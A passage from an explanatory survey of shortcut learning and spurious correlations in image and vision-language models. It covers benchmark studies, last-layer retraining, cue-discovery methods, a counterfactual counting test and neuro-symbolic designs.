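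### What accuracy on the line can hide

The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from those hospitals, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%.

Even when accuracy on new data rises steadily with accuracy on familiar data, the overall trend can hide failures within the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets on which the models most accurate on familiar data did worst. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the test set. Because such a search is designed to find unfavourable examples, it matters whether those examples have anything in common. MIT EECS's *Why it's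 critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes one recognisable group, patients with pleural conditions, for whom chest X-ray models that were better overall did worse.

A test can also miss a shortcut because it leaves the relevant correlation intact. A model trained on photographs of cows in grass could do equally well on photographs from another country if the cows there also stand in grass. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives conditions under which a change in the data reveals reliance on a spurious feature. It shows that under those conditions "accuracy on the line", the strong correlation between models' accuracy on the original data and on the changed data, disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks it examined still showed this correlation, which suggests that they don't test for harmful shortcuts.

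Whether accuracy on new data rises or falls with accuracy on familiar data can also depend on the training labels. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes networks trained on coloured digits, some with deliberately wrong labels. With enough wrong labels, networks that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate once the colour cue was weaker. When training stopped before the networks had fitted all the noisy labels, the two accuracies rose together, as they usually do.

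### Correlations in web data

Many tests of CLIP's robustness were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a dataset built to find CLIP's own weaknesses. Wang and colleagues sorted wildlife photographs by background and kept pairs of backgrounds on which one CLIP model's accuracy clearly differed. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. Other CLIP models showed similar drops, while ImageNet models were less affected. Because the backgrounds were chosen using a CLIP model's failures, the comparison favours ImageNet models, just as earlier tests had favoured CLIP.

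More web data did not reliably reduce the accuracy drop. One medium-sized CLIP model had a drop of 15.1 points when trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs and 16.0 points when trained on LAION-2B, a loosely filtered set about five times as large. The drop was 9.4 points when the model was trained on the more carefully filtered DataComp-1B. Larger models also tended to have smaller drops.

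*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that these drops may not come entirely from backgrounds. Polar bears photographed on grass may also differ in pose or distance from the camera. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) also argues that a fall in accuracy alone does not establish reliance on the background, and introduces a dataset of controlled variants to separate the two.

On Waterbirds, a more controlled test, OpenAI's CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1% on land, according to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022). Its worst-group accuracy was therefore somewhat higher than the ordinary network's in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, but far below group DRO's 91.4%. General variety in the training data helped less here than balancing the background cue.

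### A comparison of 194 vision-language models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) is the largest study of these questions. It reports zero-shot results for 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. The models came from 16 families and were trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion examples.

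The study used three benchmarks. ImageNet measures ordinary recognition across 1,000 classes. CelebA again tests hair-colour recognition, with gender as the cue. UrbanCars tests whether a model can tell urban cars from country cars. Its two cues are the background and an object beside the car, such as a traffic light or a cow. Two car types, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups.

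Sarridis and colleagues used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated:

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Model size predicted ImageNet accuracy well but had no detectable relationship with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, while data size remained a moderate predictor of worst-group accuracy. ImageNet accuracy predicted worst-group accuracy poorly. Two models that scored 83.0% and 83.1% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

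Results for the groups within UrbanCars suggest why increasing model size stopped helping. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 in the group where both cues agreed with the answer, but only 0.16 where both conflicted with it. The correlation between data size and accuracy was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.53 and 0.54. Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context points to the right answer.

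Larger models often have newer designs and better data too, so the study also compared models that differed only in size. There were 11 sets of such models, which gave 26 pairs. On average, the larger model in a pair scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on the worst group in CelebA and 4.2 points lower on the worst group in UrbanCars.

On UrbanCars, accuracy rose in 12 pairs, fell in 13 and stayed the same in one. In the published scores, the average loss comes from two related model families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, both trained on Google's WebLI data. Their nine pairs lost 14.9 points on average, while the other 17 gained 1.5. The results therefore show that increasing size does not reliably reduce reliance on shortcuts, but they are weak evidence that larger size generally makes the problem worse.

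Other studies found clearer benefits from size. Besides Wang and colleagues' result, *From What to How* (2025) reports that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling real members of a class from images containing only a misleading feature. The benefit seems to depend on the test. Of two CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, the larger did better on CounterAnimal, with a drop of 12.6 points against 16.0, but much worse on UrbanCars, with a worst-group score of 48.8% against 72.8%.

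The evidence on curation is also mixed. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars' worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap of about 25 points to curation alone, but the two averages cover different sets of models. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and on the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0%, although on CelebA those trained on the filtered data scored 81.1%, compared with 52.7% for the others. DataComp's filter selects images that match their captions well, which need not break the link between country cars and country roads.

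Architecture also had some influence. These models divide an image into square patches, and doubling the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 6.8 points across seven matched comparisons.

The study supports the claim that training data matter more than parameter count for models that match images with text. It covers no models larger than 3.6 billion parameters and does not include current systems that write answers to questions about images. The effect of size in language models is a separate question.

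### Finding cues that nobody has named

The main objection to balancing is that someone must know the cue first. Reweighting and group DRO need a label for the cue on every training example, which Ye and colleagues call a strong assumption. The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of cues. Ten two-valued cues and two answers would make 2,048 groups, which leaves fewer than three pictures per group in a dataset the size of Waterbirds.

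Approximate knowledge of the spurious attribute can still help. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst-performing original group, compared with 86.7% with the exact label and 37.8% for ordinary training. The method still depended on someone choosing an attribute related to gender.

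Automatic discovery methods try to supply the missing suspicion. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, introduced one in October 2026 for models that rank images by how well they match a query. It works as follows:

1. A captioning model describes every image in a collection, such as photographs of people.
2. A language model extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, and a clustering program merges terms with the same meaning.
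3. The model under examination ranks the images for a query such as "person".
4. The method compares how often each term occurs among the top-ranked images and in the whole collection. It reports differences that remain clear when the calculation is repeated on random resamples.

If smiling people make up 30% of the collection but 50% of the top results, the model associates smiling with the query, and this comparison reveals the association without anyone having to suggest smiling beforehand.

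The captioning model can make mistakes without reversing this result. Suppose it mentions a feature in a share $t$ of the images that contain it and in a share $f$ of those that don't. On average,

$$\text{observed difference} = (t-f)\times\text{true difference}.$$

With $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 10. The direction is right whenever $t$ is greater than $f$. The derivation assumes that the error rates are the same among the top-ranked images as elsewhere. If the captioner detects smiles more readily in the kinds of picture that the other model ranks highly, the measurement could show a difference that doesn't exist.

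Parent and colleagues tested several models on a collection of faces. For the query "person", one model over-represented Asian women by 18.7 points and smiling people by 12.3. Of the 15 associations they could check in a second collection, 14 had the same direction. They also used the terms they had discovered to predict which images a model would rank in its top 5%. With 16 terms, the predictor ranked a random top image above a random other image about 93% of the time, averaged over six queries.

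Their Waterbirds check is less informative. The method extracted frequent terms such as "water", "ocean" and "trees". This shows that the captions mention the backgrounds, but not that the method can identify which ones mislead a model about birds. SPELUNKA also cannot determine whether an association is spurious or harmful, and it can find only what the captions describe, so it might easily miss a faint scanner artefact in an X-ray.

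Even after a cue is found, using it to correct a model can fail. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tried this on the Follicles medical dataset, with cue labels from an automatic method that sorts heatmaps into clusters. With the true labels, the corrected model that scored best on validation data also did best on the final test, but with the automatic labels, choosing by validation score was about as good as choosing at random. The method may have picked out a different cue, since its clusters seemed to differ roughly by follicle size.

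## The view that models learn the intended concept but do not rely on it

A network that classifies birds by their backgrounds may still have learned to recognise birds. On this view, training teaches the network the intended concept, but its final decision gives too much weight to the background. If so, developers could repair a trained model by changing how it uses what it has learned.

The claim is easiest to state for an image classifier whose last layer is linear. The earlier layers turn a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $z(x)$, called *features*, and the last layer computes a weighted sum:

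$$\text{score}(x) = w\cdot z(x) + c.$$

On the view discussed here, $z(x)$ contains the information needed for the right answer, but the weights $w$ are wrong. If gradient starvation instead stops a network from learning the intended concept, $z(x)$ will lack that information.

### Signs that the concept is present

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They tested each network on ordinary pictures and on pictures of birds on a plain grey background.

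| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained without any mismatched backgrounds did very badly on the worst group, yet it classified birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained only on images of that kind (95.5%). The network was not retrained between the two tests, so it could already classify birds without using the background.

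These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have given them some of the features they used to recognize birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with an easy digit, 0 or 1, above a harder image that determined the answer. When the digit agreed with the answer in every training picture, worst-group accuracy was 0%. But a new linear classifier fitted to the same features could still identify the harder image accurately if that image was another digit or a piece of clothing.

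This failed when the harder image was a photograph of a car or truck. But when the digit disagreed with the answer in 1% of training pictures, the classifier succeeded on the photographs too. A perfect and much simpler cue can keep a network from learning the intended concept properly, but a few exceptions to the cue may be enough for the network to learn the concept, even if it does not rely on it.

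### Refitting the last layer

If only the final weights are wrong, replacing them should fix the model. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), a form of *last-layer retraining*. It works as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the full, unbalanced dataset.
2. Freeze all layers except the last, and discard the last layer's weights.
3. Collect a small set with equally many examples from each group, preferably ones the network has not trained on.
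4. Fit a new linear layer to the frozen features of those examples, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.
5. Compare worst-group accuracy before and after.

Suppose one feature, $b$, is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another, $g$, is +1 for water and −1 for land. If the original last layer computes $b + 2g$, a waterbird on land scores $1 - 2 = -1$ and the network classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced set, $g$ matches the bird only half the time, so the new layer gives it almost no weight. The score becomes roughly $b$, and the same bird now scores about +1. Real networks behave somewhat like this. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues could approximate a picture's score by adding a score for the bird to a score for the background.

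They published these worst-group accuracies in 2022, with group DRO for comparison:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | After refitting the last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

In CivilComments, the task is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and the cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. Refitting roughly matched group DRO on most of these datasets, even though it needs cue labels only for a smaller separate set rather than for every training example. On Waterbirds, refitting lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that refitting finds and strengthens a part of the network that already computes the intended rule, like the separate subnetworks in their XOR model.

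Later results were more mixed. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions, in which the cue was a coloured patch beside the lesion. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly. Neither group contains the cue, so part of the gain may have come from the model answering "malignant" more often and not from better use of the lesion.

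Refitting the last layer also did less to change a preference for texture over shape. When the two conflicted, an ImageNet network based 21.4% of its decisions on shape. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting on pictures with altered textures, but training the whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%. Much of the preference evidently lay in the earlier layers.

### Where the network stores the cue

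Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, examined individual neurons in the layer that feeds the final decision. Their *neuron spurious score* measures how much of a neuron's heatmap falls on the cue. For neuron $i$ and picture $j$, let $b_{ij}$ mark the pixels that the heatmap highlights most strongly, and let $m_j$ mark the pixels that belong to the cue. Over $N$ pictures, the score is

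$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum b_{ij}\,m_j}{\sum b_{ij}},$$

where the inner sums run over pixels. If a heatmap highlights 100 pixels and 70 of them lie on the coloured patch, that picture contributes 0.7.

In a ResNet18 trained on pictures of skin lesions, scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. High-scoring neurons responded mainly to the patch and low-scoring ones to the lesion, while those in between responded to one or the other depending on the picture. Le and colleagues found no clear set of neurons devoted to the cue in a vision transformer, a network that compares all parts of a picture with one another.

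Switching off the ResNet18 neurons that scored above 0.7 raised accuracy on the worst group, malignant lesions with a patch, only from 37% to 40%, while DFR raised it to 71%. DFR also set 80% of the last layer's weights to zero, yet the average score fell only from 0.40 to 0.39. In the transformer, worst-group accuracy rose from 16% to 76%, while the average score rose from 0.23 to 0.26. Le and colleagues conclude that DFR improves how neurons work together without truly eliminating the spurious correlation.

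An unchanged average score does not show that the answers still depend on the cue, however. Suppose one neuron computes $b + g$ and another computes $g$. The last layer can recover the bird by subtracting:

$$(b+g) - g = b.$$

Here the neuron that responds only to the background helps cancel the background's influence. Switching it off would leave $b + g$, which is zero for a waterbird on land. The average score ignores the sign and size of each neuron's weight, so it cannot distinguish this kind of cancellation from continued reliance on the background. It also inherits the weaknesses of heatmaps.

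The cue and the concept can be hard to separate in earlier layers too. Le and colleagues searched the whole network for connections to remove, using training data that excluded benign lesions with patches. Removing those connections made the network much less sensitive to patches, but accuracy on malignant lesions without patches fell from 57% to 49%. Some of the connections that carried information about patches apparently also helped the network recognise cancer.

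### Penalising the wrong reasons

Last-layer retraining corrects a model after it has learned a shortcut. In 2017, Ross and colleagues proposed a method called *right for the right reasons*, which discourages the shortcut during training. Somebody marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and training penalises the model for relying on them. In simplified form, training minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\sum_i m_i\,a_i^2.$$

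Here $m_i$ is 1 if pixel $i$ lies in a region marked as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, $a_i$ measures how strongly that pixel affects the output, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. For the horse pictures with source tags, a person would mark the lower left corner. The penalty would then apply to a model that used the tag instead of the horse, even when its answer was correct.

The penalty can change every layer, so the network need not have learned the concept beforehand. But marking a region works only if the cue occupies its own part of the image. An annotator cannot isolate a colour cast that covers the whole picture, or the size of the object the model is supposed to classify, by marking a region.

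A later method, RR-ClArC, replaces the marked region with a direction in the network's internal activity. One way to find the direction is to take examples of a single class and subtract the average activity without the cue from the average activity with it. If $v$ is the resulting direction, $a$ the activity and $f$ the part of the network that follows, the penalty is essentially

$$\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

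which is large when a small move along $v$ changes the output a lot. A related method, P-ClArC, moves every example to the same position along $v$, so that later layers cannot use differences in that direction. Both methods can damage the intended concept if $v$ partly represents it as well.

### Five corrections compared

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares five of these methods on nine versions of five image datasets. For each version, the study trained one ResNet18 from scratch and applied every method to that biased network. Eight versions had only 800 training images, with eight in each rare group, and 200 validation images, with two in each rare group.

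The remaining method is *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD). A generator alters each picture just enough to change the model's answer, and a teacher judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. For example, if a bolder watermark changes the model's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the model trains on the altered picture, labelled "not smiling".

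The table averages the study's results over all nine versions. *Average group accuracy* gives every group equal weight.

| Method | What people must supply | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | Cue labels for a small balanced set | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Cue labels for all training and validation pictures | 71.3% | 48.4% |
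| P-ClArC | Cue labels for a representative sample | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Cue labels for a representative sample | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | A teacher's judgement of the altered pictures | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions, though it brought no improvement on one version of a cancer dataset. It was also the only method that needed no cue labels. The labels produced automatically for the other methods were too poor to use on four versions.

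The comparison favours CFKD in one respect, because only CFKD had a teacher trained on balanced data, a network that stood in for a human expert. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also helped to develop CFKD.

DFR, by contrast, had to reuse pictures the network had already trained on, usually just 32 of them. The network had memorised almost all of these, so there was little error for the new weights to correct. On the Follicles dataset, DFR had 372 pictures, and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. DFR raised average group accuracy there from 72.5% to 82.7%, second only to CFKD.

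CFKD's success is good evidence that the features are adequate, because in this study CFKD, like DFR, retrained only the last layer. In a synthetic dataset called Squares, the answer depends on the brightness of a small square, and the spurious cue is the brightness of the background. On the version with the stronger correlation, DFR reached an average group accuracy of 52.1% and CFKD reached 94.5%, using the same frozen features. The study suggests that DFR did poorly because changing only the last layer may not be enough for such simple data, but CFKD's result counts against that explanation. The features already contained what the task required, but DFR lacked the examples to find the right weights.

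### From decodable to usable

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that last-layer retraining can succeed only if ordinary training has taught the network the intended feature. Researchers often support that assumption by decoding the feature from the network's activity, but successful decoding does not prove that the network could have used the feature.

The XOR task shows why. Suppose a network's last layer receives the two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ unchanged. Together they determine the answer, $-x_1x_2$, and a decoder with a hidden layer could learn to compute it perfectly. The network's own last layer could not, because it is linear, and no weighted sum of the two numbers separates the cases where they match from the cases where they differ. A powerful enough decoder could even identify a bird from the raw pixels, before the network had processed them.

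Last-layer retraining avoids this problem because the new layer has the same form as the old one, so the original network could have had any weights that retraining finds. But the balanced examples supply information that the original training data did not emphasise, so success does not mean that the network would have found those weights from that data alone.

The test with grey backgrounds gives more direct evidence, since the network answered correctly with its original weights. It shows that the network could use the bird when the background gave no conflicting cue. To find out whether a model can also use the intended feature when a cue contradicts it, researchers need to keep both in the input and change how the model processes them.

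### Counting from the picture or from memory

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, ran such a test on vision-language models that answer questions about images. They generated 554 pairs of pictures, each with one normal image and one counterfactual image showing an unusual number of some part, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. The models had to choose the correct number from four options. Earlier tests with altered images had often used large counts, which are hard in themselves, so most of the numbers in this test were small.

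Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the counterfactual ones. The majority vote of 25 screened human participants per image was right for 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the counterfactual ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal images, 96.9%, but got 47.5% on the counterfactual ones. The open-weight model Gemma-4-31B did better on the counterfactual images, with 64.6%.

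The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the counterfactual images and another wrong number for 11.4%. The usual number therefore accounted for 77% of the errors, whereas it would account for a third if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. Models were especially likely to give the usual number when a part was missing. The familiar object acted as a cue to the number of parts, just as the background acts as a cue to the type of bird.

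Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to weaken that cue. Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that the models recognised the object from the image. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some images had unrealistic counts. Turning on reasoning in the four models that supported it raised their accuracy by 3.8 points on average.

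The most relevant experiment changed the models' *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the computation. In two models examined closely, the parts to be counted had received 35% and 20% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. To test whether attention made a difference, the researchers multiplied the weight on those parts by two or three in selected *attention heads*, the units that compute it. If the parts initially have 10% of a head's attention, tripling their weight gives them

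$$\frac{3\times 0.10}{3\times 0.10 + 0.90} = 25\%.$$

Accuracy on the counterfactual images rose in all 14 open-weight models, by 3.3 points on average, and the share of answers giving the usual number fell by 4.0 points. This supports the view that models fail to use evidence they already have. The images and trained weights stayed the same and no new decoder was fitted, so when an answer became correct, the model's own later layers had produced the right number from existing visual information.

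The gain is small compared with the 42-point gap between normal and counterfactual images, and it is an upper estimate because Alzahrani and colleagues chose the best of 12 settings for each model. They also located the relevant parts for the models with hand-drawn boxes. For half the models, the best setting also made the selected heads ignore the rest of the image. The experiment shows that unused evidence explains some of the errors, but it does not show whether the models had represented the correct number in the many cases where redirecting attention did not help.

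## The view that concepts and rules should be built in

The remedies described so far mostly leave a network to learn from examples what its answers should depend on. Better data or a refitted last layer may make the intended rule easier to find, but advocates of hybrid, or *neuro-symbolic*, systems want designers to write that rule down. In these systems, a neural network turns an input into symbols, such as "red light" or "the digit 4", and explicit rules or a program derive the answer from them.

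### The advocates' case

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is one of the best-known advocates. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he describes a simple network that learns to copy four-digit binary numbers. Its training examples are all even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The network copies new even numbers correctly but typically gets odd ones wrong:

| Input | Right output | Typical network output |
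|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

"The last digit is always 0" fits every training example, just as the location rule fitted the stars and moons. Gradient descent cannot correct this rule from these data, because a weight's update is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. The last input is always 0, so the weights leading from it never change. Marcus found that adding hidden layers or making them larger did not help.

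A programmer would write the rule as $f(x) = x$. The *variable* $x$ is a placeholder for any value, so the rule covers 1111 even if nobody has tried it. Marcus calls operations over variables "the only known solution" to this kind of failure, though a partial one, because they do not explain how a system learns. He therefore wants to combine them with neural networks.

The copying example doesn't show that explicit symbols are necessary. A network that applied the same weights at every position would also copy odd numbers, because what it learned about the first three digits would carry over to the fourth. Its designer would have built in the assumption that all positions work alike, but without writing a rule.

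Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, stress that rules can be exact and apply beyond the training examples. If a network's job is to add two handwritten digits, they argue, people would want the calculation "to be precise and to extrapolate well". They also give the example of ancestry, which two rules are enough to define: a parent is an ancestor, and a parent of an ancestor is an ancestor. These rules cover family chains of any length, including chains longer than any in the training data. By contrast, Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, describes neural models for robots that handled small versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle but failed as the number of rings grew.

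Advocates also expect people to be able to read and correct a hybrid system. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) proposes extracting knowledge from networks so that people can interpret it, ask what-if questions and intervene. If a system's rules included "an animal on grass is a cow", a reader could find and delete that rule. In an ordinary network, the same shortcut may be spread over thousands of weights.

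In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) restate the case for built-in concepts and rules in the age of large language models. They argue that neural networks can give answers that break known constraints, and that they perform poorly when conditions differ from training. They consider hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods probably necessary for progress but not sufficient. However, they define hybrids broadly enough to include a language model that runs code in an interpreter. Many current AI products already fit that definition, so their successes and failures provide little evidence about whether designers should build in concepts and rules.

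### From picture to symbols to answer

A narrower definition makes the claim easier to examine. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a design with two parts:

1. The *concept extractor*, a neural network, takes an input $x$ and gives a probability $p(c\mid x)$ to each possible list of concept values $c = (c_1,\dots,c_k)$.
2. The *inference layer* applies the rules $K$ to each list. If the rules fully determine the answer, $p(y\mid c;K)$ is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others.
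3. The system adds up the probabilities of all the lists that lead to the same answer:

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_c p(y\mid c;K)\,p(c\mid x).$$

The standard illustration is adding two handwritten digits. The input is a pair of pictures, the concepts are the two digits, and the only rule is that the answer equals their sum. Suppose the pictures show a 4 and a 5. The extractor gives the first picture a 70% chance of being a 4 and 30% of being a 9. It gives the second an 80% chance of being a 5 and 20% of being a 0. It treats the pictures separately, so the probabilities multiply:

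| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 9 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 14 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 4 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 9 |

Two readings give 9, so its probability is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, and the system answers 9.

The training data contain the right sums but no labels for the digits. The reading "4 and 5" has 0.56/0.62, or 90%, of the total probability of the readings that give 9. A training step therefore raises the probability that the first picture is a 4 from 70% towards 90%, and that the second is a 5 from 80% towards 90%. Over many pairs, the extractor can learn to read digits with only the sums as labels, although correct sums do not guarantee correct digits.

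This design limits how a spurious cue can affect the answer. If ink colour happened to predict the sum in training, an ordinary classifier could learn to predict the sum directly from colour. In the hybrid system, colour can change the sum only by changing which digits the extractor reads.

The rule also extends to cases that the training labels do not cover. Two single digits add up to at most 18, so a classifier trained on those sums has no output for 57. A hybrid system can read each digit of two longer numbers with the same extractor and then add the numbers exactly. But reading errors still accumulate as the numbers get longer. An extractor that is right on 99% of digits would read both numbers correctly 96% of the time if they had two digits each, but only 82% of the time if they had ten digits each.

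### Where the rules act

Hybrid designs differ in whether they apply the rules during training, when the system answers, or both. This choice affects whether the system's answers can contradict its own concepts.

| Design | Role of the rules in training | Role of the rules in answering | Do outputs always obey the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | None; a layer learns to map concepts to answers | None | No |
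| DeepProbLog | Add up the readings that give the right answer | Derive the answer | Yes |
| Semantic loss | Define a penalty | None | No |
| Logic tensor network | Score how well the concepts fit the answer | Score the possible answers | Not always |
| Abductive learning | Supply corrected concepts as training labels | Derive the answer | Yes |

A *concept bottleneck model* predicts named concepts and then uses only those predictions to choose an answer. The second step is usually learned, so people choose the concepts but not the rules. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) notes that such models need a fixed vocabulary and are prone to *leakage*, in which the concept scores carry information beyond the concepts themselves. For example, small differences in the score for "webbed feet" might reveal whether the background is water, and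 the second step could learn to use them.

*DeepProbLog*, a programming language for hybrid systems, follows the formula above. It combines a neural network with probabilistic logic and assigns a probability of exactly zero to any answer that contradicts the rules. The drawback is that the sum can be very large, since ten pictures of digits have ten billion possible readings. DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling the rules into a circuit that exploits repeated structure, but the hardest cases remain intractable.

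*Semantic loss* uses the same probabilities as a training penalty. A network predicts both the concepts and the answer, and training adds

$$-\log \sum_{c\,:\,(c,y)\text{ satisfies }K} p(c\mid x).$$

In the digit example, the readings consistent with 9 have a total probability of 0.62, which gives a penalty of 0.48. The penalty falls to zero when their total probability reaches 1. After training, the network answers without using the rules. This saves memory and computation, but the network could read a new pair of digits as 4 and 5 and still answer 10.

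A *logic tensor network* replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can work on the rules. In its usual version, "and" becomes multiplication. If "there is a red light" is true to degree 0.9, then "there is a red light and there is a red light" is true only to degree 0.81. Two logically equivalent ways of writing a rule can therefore affect training differently. The system takes the most likely concepts and picks the answer that best satisfies the graded rules. According to Marconato and colleagues, the output can still be inconsistent.

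*Abductive learning* works backwards from the right answer. Suppose the extractor reads two digits as 9 and 5, but the correct sum is 9. Changing one digit could give either 4 and 5 or 9 and 0. The closer correction is selected using a distance measure chosen by the designers, and the extractor then trains on that correction as if it were a human label. The rules do not have to be differentiable, so designers can use an ordinary logic solver.

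Even the guaranteed designs ensure only that the answer fits the concepts that the extractor found. For example, a driving system with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" cannot answer "go" when it recognises a pedestrian, but it can answer "go" without breaking the rule if it misses the pedestrian and sees no red light.

### Early evidence from simple scenes

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019), by Mao, Gan and colleagues, was an early success for this approach. It used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple objects that vary in shape, size, colour and material. The system finds the objects in a picture and turns a question about them into a short program. "How many red cubes are there?" might become "keep the red objects, keep the cubes, count". An executor then runs the program on the objects.

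The system learned from pictures, questions and answers, without labels for the concepts or the programs, though its object detector had trained on 4,000 generated pictures with boxes drawn around the objects. After training on 5,000 of CLEVR's 70,000 training pictures, the system identified object properties with about 99% accuracy but was less accurate on spatial relations. In a counting test of its concepts, it beat one earlier neural model by 8% and attention-based models by more than 2%.

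*Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) describes another test, in which the system was trained only on small scenes and simple questions. It then handled larger scenes and more complex questions, while the accuracy of every comparison model dropped significantly. The result supports the claim that explicit programs help a system recombine what it has learned. It is less informative about shortcuts, because the test made the scenes and questions harder but did not reverse a misleading correlation.

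In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) planted such correlations in CLEVR scenes to make a dataset called CLEVR-Hans. In the smaller version, scenes in one class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training and validation pictures but has a random colour in the test pictures. In another class, a small sphere is always metal until the test, when it can also be rubber. The third class has no planted cue. The larger version has seven classes, four of them with misleading cues.

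Marking pixels cannot single out the cube's grey colour, because the colour covers the same pixels as the cube. Stammer and colleagues' system first lists each object's properties, with a separate entry for colour. A second neural network classifies the scene from that list, so training can penalise reliance on the wrong entries instead of the wrong pixels. The table compares this system with an ordinary image network that received feedback marking the relevant objects in the picture.

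| Model | Three classes: validation | Three classes: test | Seven classes: test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, no feedback | 99.6% | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Image network, feedback on image regions | 99.7% | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Hybrid, no feedback | 98.6% | 81.7% | 91.0% |
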